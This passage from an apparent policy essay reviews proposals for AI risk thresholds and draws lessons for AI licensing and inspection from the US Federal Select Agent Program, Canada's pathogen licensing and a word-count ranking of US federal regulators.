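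Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating risk as the main argument against relying on risk thresholds. There is little data from past incidents, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The information needed is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. One partial remedy is to ask separate assessors about each step towards a biological attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result.

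A number therefore clarifies what a threshold means, but doesn't make it easy to verify that a model has crossed it. Experts who used to disagree about the word "significant" could instead disagree about whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. This is some progress, because they would have to state assumptions that others could check, but it falls short of the aim of the UK guidance.

The authors anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that very low probabilities are hard to measure and that even subjective estimates may not be possible for some risks, so they suggested using qualitative thresholds alongside the numbers. Caputo and colleagues similarly recommend numbers where modelling is possible and systematic scenarios where the error bars are too large. They think cybersecurity is a promising place to start, because organisations already report attacks and AI will probably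 cause minor harm there before it causes major harm. There is much less data on bioterrorism. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anyone.

Koessler and colleagues propose using the numbers less directly. A company would first choose a risk threshold, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally estimate the level of ability at which the risk would pass the threshold. In practice, it would mostly test for that level of ability instead of estimating the risk afresh for every model. This is close to the advice in the 2024 paper that companies link their capability tests to societal risk tolerances. It also seems the most defensible version of that paper's idea, since a rough estimate can help show that a capability threshold is far too high or too low, even if it is too uncertain to use in deciding whether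 to release a particular model.

### What companies and regulators have adopted

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could express these as capabilities instead of probabilities. When Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies in December 2025, none had set a tolerance that specified both probability and severity, though some had specified severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For some kinds of misuse, xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

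Some companies have set numerical thresholds for capabilities. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is progress comparable to that from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders could check this threshold more easily than a 1-in-10,000 risk, but it doesn't measure how dangerous such a model would be.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, takes up the 2024 paper's criticism that thresholds are too vague to verify, but favours a different solution. He wants standards bodies to list the smaller abilities a model needs before it can do something very dangerous, and companies to base their thresholds on that list. This would avoid estimating tiny probabilities, but someone would still have to decide which of these abilities makes a model too risky, and therefore how much risk to accept.

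The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, including their risk tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, based on model capabilities and set in advance, so a company cannot loosen its tolerance just before a release. But each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. An earlier draft, which Pistillo quotes, asked signatories to put their tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" where possible.

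## Lessons from regulators outside AI

In some other dangerous fields, governments decide who may do the work as well as how much risk is acceptable. In *Catching Bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied, for example, the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which registers and inspects American laboratories that hold "select agents", listed pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. They thought the programme was relevant to AI because, as in AI, biology changes quickly, its worst risks are highly uncertain, and harm can occur during research, before there is any product to regulate.

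They read official reviews and academic papers, and interviewed three former officials of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), all with experience as inspectors. One had since taken a senior post at a laboratory that the programme inspects.

### How the programme works

CDC regulates the agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates those that threaten crops or livestock. A laboratory must register with one of them before it can possess, use or transfer any listed agent. Registration covers only specific agents, so a laboratory approved for anthrax must apply again to add plague.

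To register, a laboratory must write plans for preventing theft, protecting staff from infection and responding to accidents. It must also appoint someone to make sure it follows the rules, and pass an inspection. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will handle the agents. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. The programme barred 18 people that year, seven because the FBI had identified them as in the country unlawfully.

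Inspectors return every three years to decide whether to renew the registration, and at least once in between, often unannounced. They also come when a laboratory wants to make a major change or has had a serious accident. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the programme can suspend or revoke its registration, and the laboratory must then stop the work immediately. Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for some experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs in a way that could make the disease harder to control.

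### Evidence that it reduces risk

Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably made the United States safer. Before it existed, there were no national rules on using these agents. It suspended or revoked 10 registrations from 2003 to 2016, and about 300 laboratories and other organisations were registered at the end of that period. Between January 2014 and December 2021, CDC received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. It found that 20 of them needed it, and refused 8 (Anderson-Samways and Acharya's summary rounds the 8 up to about 10).

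The sanctions show that the programme enforces its rules, but not how much risk it has removed. If about 300 organisations were registered throughout, roughly one in 400 had its registration suspended or revoked in a typical year. The paper considers 10 out of 300 a reasonably high proportion and takes it as a sign that the programme makes a difference. But the programme's staff carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and suspended or revoked no registrations, and their annual report treats the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. A low count could mean that laboratories are careful or that inspectors miss problems, so it can't settle whether the programme makes a difference.

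The eight refusals are better evidence because each one stopped a specific proposed experiment, but we still can't tell from them how likely any of those experiments was to cause an outbreak.

According to the annual report, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illnesses among people outside since 2003. In 2024 laboratories reported 273 releases, a category that includes staff exposures, and none caused illness. This is reassuring, but there is no comparable record from before 2003, and catastrophic releases are rare enough that two decades might have passed without one even without regulation.

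All three interviewees thought registration was effective, but this is weak support because all three had worked for the programme. The one who is now subject to inspections complained that a colleague faced a year's wait to register. Some waits are much longer. In 2024, the programme approved an application that dated from 2019. Burdens like these could hold back research on defences against disease, but a 2015 literature review cited in the paper found contradictory evidence on whether they do.

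### Licensing AI development

The authors' main positive lesson is that governments could require a licence to develop the riskiest AI models, as well as to release them. Most licensing schemes apply only once a company wants to sell or use a product. FSAP is a rare exception, and the authors like that it leaves alone laboratories that do harmless work. They want an AI licence to be similarly narrow, so that it does not stifle innovation or entrench the leading companies.

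One interviewee explained that pathogen research needs regulating because researchers must handle a dangerous ingredient from the start, whereas with cars the danger comes from the finished product. AI is somewhere in between. A model is harmless when training begins, but it could be stolen before release, which makes a good case for rules that apply before then.

It is harder to say when they should start, because an AI regulator could not use a list of named organisms. According to the paper, the requirement should cover the "highest-risk models", but FSAP offers no method for identifying them before training.

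In an editorial note, they acknowledge that some of their lessons are only loosely connected to the case. Some are proposals that AI experts already had reason to favour, for which FSAP is merely an interesting model, and others are general points about regulation. Licensing is their example of the first kind. The case study shows that a government can license dangerous research for two decades without ending it. This doesn't show that licensing would work for AI, so they go somewhat too far when they infer from FSAP's effectiveness that an AI licensing regime "could indeed work".

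The government first regulated transfers of select agents after a hoax, and extended the rules to possession only after the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001. The authors suggest that equally strict rules for AI development might come only after a comparable shock.

### Government inspectors and outside experts

FSAP uses its own inspectors rather than private auditors. Most laboratory staff who spoke to the US Government Accountability Office thought the inspectors had appropriate expertise, and many inspectors have doctorates in microbiology or related fields. But internal reviews in 2015 and 2016 found that inspectors' skills varied a lot and that many wanted more training. One former inspector said that some recruits came straight from university and got five days of training.

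Anderson-Samways and Acharya would keep government inspectors but train them continuously and have outsiders advise them and check their findings. British inspectors, for instance, can consult committees of external experts about new pathogens.

The best argument for outside checks comes from one of the programme's failures. Dugway, a US Army facility, ignored its own tests showing that a batch of anthrax was still above the permitted concentration, and shipped it. The Department of Health and Human Services later recommended considering independent testing. It gave no clear reason, but the authors guess that Dugway would have found an outsider's result harder to ignore. The same reasoning supports external verification of AI companies' test results.

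I doubt the lesson about inspectors transfers as well, and the authors have similar doubts. Government already funds much of the life sciences and runs some of their important institutions, so it can recruit people who know the work. AI companies pay far more than a regulator could, so an AI agency might need outside experts to do much of the inspecting, whereas FSAP needs them mainly for advice.

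### Why a fixed list is not enough

Checklist-based regulation applies fixed requirements to listed hazards, while risk-based regulation requires an assessment of the risk in each case. FSAP is mostly checklist-based. It puts the most dangerous agents in a higher tier with stricter requirements, but everyone handling agents in the same tier follows the same list.

This has advantages. Nobody has to do a new risk assessment to know that Ebola virus needs strict containment. Inspectors also need less judgement to check clear requirements. Even experts forget steps in complicated tasks, which is why surgical checklists have reduced deaths.

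Laboratories can also prepare for a checklist. In a study of about 2,250 violations, unannounced inspections found more of the high-risk ones than scheduled inspections did, and two interviewees said that laboratories tidy up or fudge data before a planned visit. The paper therefore suggests that AI regulators keep their checklists secret, update them often and possibly make surprise visits. Secrecy makes sense for test questions, because a company could otherwise train its model to pass them, but it makes less sense for safety requirements, which companies can't follow without knowing them.

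The bigger problem is that the list names only pathogens already known to be dangerous, but a researcher could start with an unlisted virus and make it deadlier or more contagious. FSAP's special approvals cover only a few kinds of experiment, mostly on agents already listed, so this work could fall outside the programme entirely. Adding more pathogens to the list would not solve this, because experts disagree about which ones someone could turn into a pandemic threat. All three interviewees agreed that the programme handles such risks poorly.

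In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered regulating organisms according to dangerous traits predicted from their genetic sequences. It concluded that it would take decades, and perhaps more than a century, for such predictions to become reliable enough for regulation. It also warned that the ability to predict a dangerous sequence would help people design one. The committee suggested the more modest step of creating a database of worrying sequences, marked with a "yellow flag".

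Anderson-Samways and Acharya see a parallel with predicting what AI models will be able to do. They suggest a similar database of early warning signs, such as behaviours that earlier models showed before they became dangerous, and a way to pause development while prediction improves. The parallel is limited because evaluators can run a finished model and see what it does, whereas confirming that a sequence is deadly might mean making the pathogen. Testing is imperfect too, but the committee's pessimism applies mainly to decisions that a regulator must make before training, including whether to grant a development licence.

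Officials have repeatedly proposed making FSAP more risk-based, with little result. One interviewee said this is because people at CDC and in the laboratories worry that they lack the expertise to assess risks properly, and because CDC worries about liability. Under a checklist, CDC can blame a laboratory for not following the list, but if its own inspectors misjudged a risk, the mistake would be CDC's. An AI regulator could easily have the same incentive to prefer checklists.

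### The Canadian alternative

The authors prefer Canada's model, which combines the two approaches. Laboratories need a licence for a broad range of work with human pathogens, including those not on a list of especially sensitive agents. To get one, a research laboratory must submit a plan for controlling its risks, including those from engineered pathogens. Work with the listed agents faces stricter rules but makes up only 0.2% of the regulated work.

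A Canadian laboratory must write something like an AI company's safety framework before the government will license it. This requirement seems a more useful precedent for AI than the American list because it can cover a hazard that nobody has named yet. Its weakness, which company frameworks share, is that the people who want to do the work make the first assessment.

There is little evidence that Canada's approach works better in practice. The paper cites a *Science* article that describes Canada as addressing "key elements" of the problem, and one interviewee who had a weak impression that it was a good example. It gives no figures on refused licences or accidents. Its case for Canada is about the design of the rules, and I find it persuasive on that point.

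Little has changed in the United States since 2023. The government revised FSAP's list in January 2025, but the programme still works from a list. It had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024, and the number has mostly fallen since 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties outside FSAP. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* notes that other federal oversight applies mainly to government-funded research.

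Others have reached similar conclusions about these gaps. The Federation of American Scientists calls the underlying problem a "streetlight effect", in which each part of the system notices only the dangers its existing tools can handle. *Identifying and Closing Gaps in the Federal Select Agent Program*, a RAND study by Williams, Popescu and Berke (2025), proposes ways to mitigate the programme's gaps as biotechnology advances. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* makes a more ambitious proposal, to put FSAP under a new independent agency that oversees life-science research regardless of who funds it.

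### A search of all federal agencies

Researchers had mostly chosen case studies like this one by intuition, and could easily have missed better ones. Four months later, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Relevant Regulatory Precedents*, tried to search more systematically. They took the properties that seemed important in earlier case studies, including the one on FSAP, and looked for US agencies that scored highly on them. Five of their measures survived:

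| Measure | What they counted | Top agency | Environmental Protection Agency (percentile) | Food and Drug Administration (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in regulations | Environmental Protection Agency | 100 | 98 |
| Expertise | Share of staff with doctorates | National Science Foundation | 96 | No data |
| Enforcement | Large fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500 | Securities and Exchange Commission | 98 | 90 |
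| Risk assessment | Terms such as "risk-based" in regulations | Federal Reserve | 99 | 95 |
| Uncertainty | Terms such as "sensitivity analysis" in regulations | Environmental Protection Agency | 100 | 0 |

The enforcement score averages the total value of the fines, the number above $30 million, and the number above 0.1% of the company's market value. The overall score averages whichever of the five measures an agency had, each put on a scale from 0 to 1. On the final scale, also from 0 to 1, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came first with 1, the Federal Reserve came second with 0.54, and the average agency scored 0.03.

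A score of 1 means only that no agency did better overall. Still, the EPA's place at the top seems fairly well supported. It was at or above the 95th percentile on every measure, and the five people interviewed for the paper, academics and former officials with broad knowledge of regulation, mentioned it for every property they discussed.

The Federal Reserve's second place is more doubtful. By my calculation, over half of its score comes from the count of risk terms, and almost half of those terms are in a single rule about how much capital banks must hold. The search included variants of "risk-weigh", and capital rules require banks to weight their assets by risk, so many of the matches probably refer to a standard formula rather than an assessment of an unfamiliar danger.

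Counting words also favours agencies with long rulebooks, and it can miss what regulators do from day to day, as three interviewees warned. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scored zero on uncertainty, although two interviewees said it deals well with uncertain risks. Using fines as a measure has a similar problem, because the FDA usually makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them.

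Some of the rules that scored highly are plainly not models for AI, such as those on growing hemp and sounding locomotive horns. The Energy Department's top rule concerns the energy efficiency of consumer appliances, but its second-ranked rule, on the safety of nuclear facilities, is much more promising.

They had also planned a sixth measure, for tail risks, which are unlikely but would cause very large harm. To test their word lists, they asked experts whether each term fitted the property it was supposed to capture. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.86 for risk assessment, 0.38 for uncertainty and -0.02 for tail risk. The authors discarded the tail-risk results as invalid. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation would have come first on this measure, with 136 matches against 8 for the runner-up, apparently because it offers farmers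 "catastrophic risk protection".

This is a serious gap, because tail risks are the main reason to regulate advanced AI differently from other software. Two of the five interviewees thought no US agency explicitly tries to deal with these risks, while others named the EPA, the Department of Homeland Security or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. FSAP's trouble with engineered pathogens may therefore be fairly typical of American regulation.

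The search would not have led anyone to FSAP, since neither CDC nor APHIS is among the 16 regulators on the final list. None of the five measures captures whether an agency licenses research, and a large department's totals can hide a small programme. A low score is therefore not a good reason to ignore a regulator, though a high one mostly means that it deserves a closer look. Anderson-Samways and colleagues similarly offer the agencies as candidates for case studies, not as models to copy or a definitive ranking.

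Of the candidates Anderson-Samways and Acharya single out, the office that licenses commercial rocket launches looks especially worth studying. Operators must analyse the safety of a flight as well as meet fixed requirements, which is close to the combination the two admired in Canada. It would be useful to know how the office judges those analyses when a rocket has little flight history, since an AI regulator would face the same problem with almost every model.
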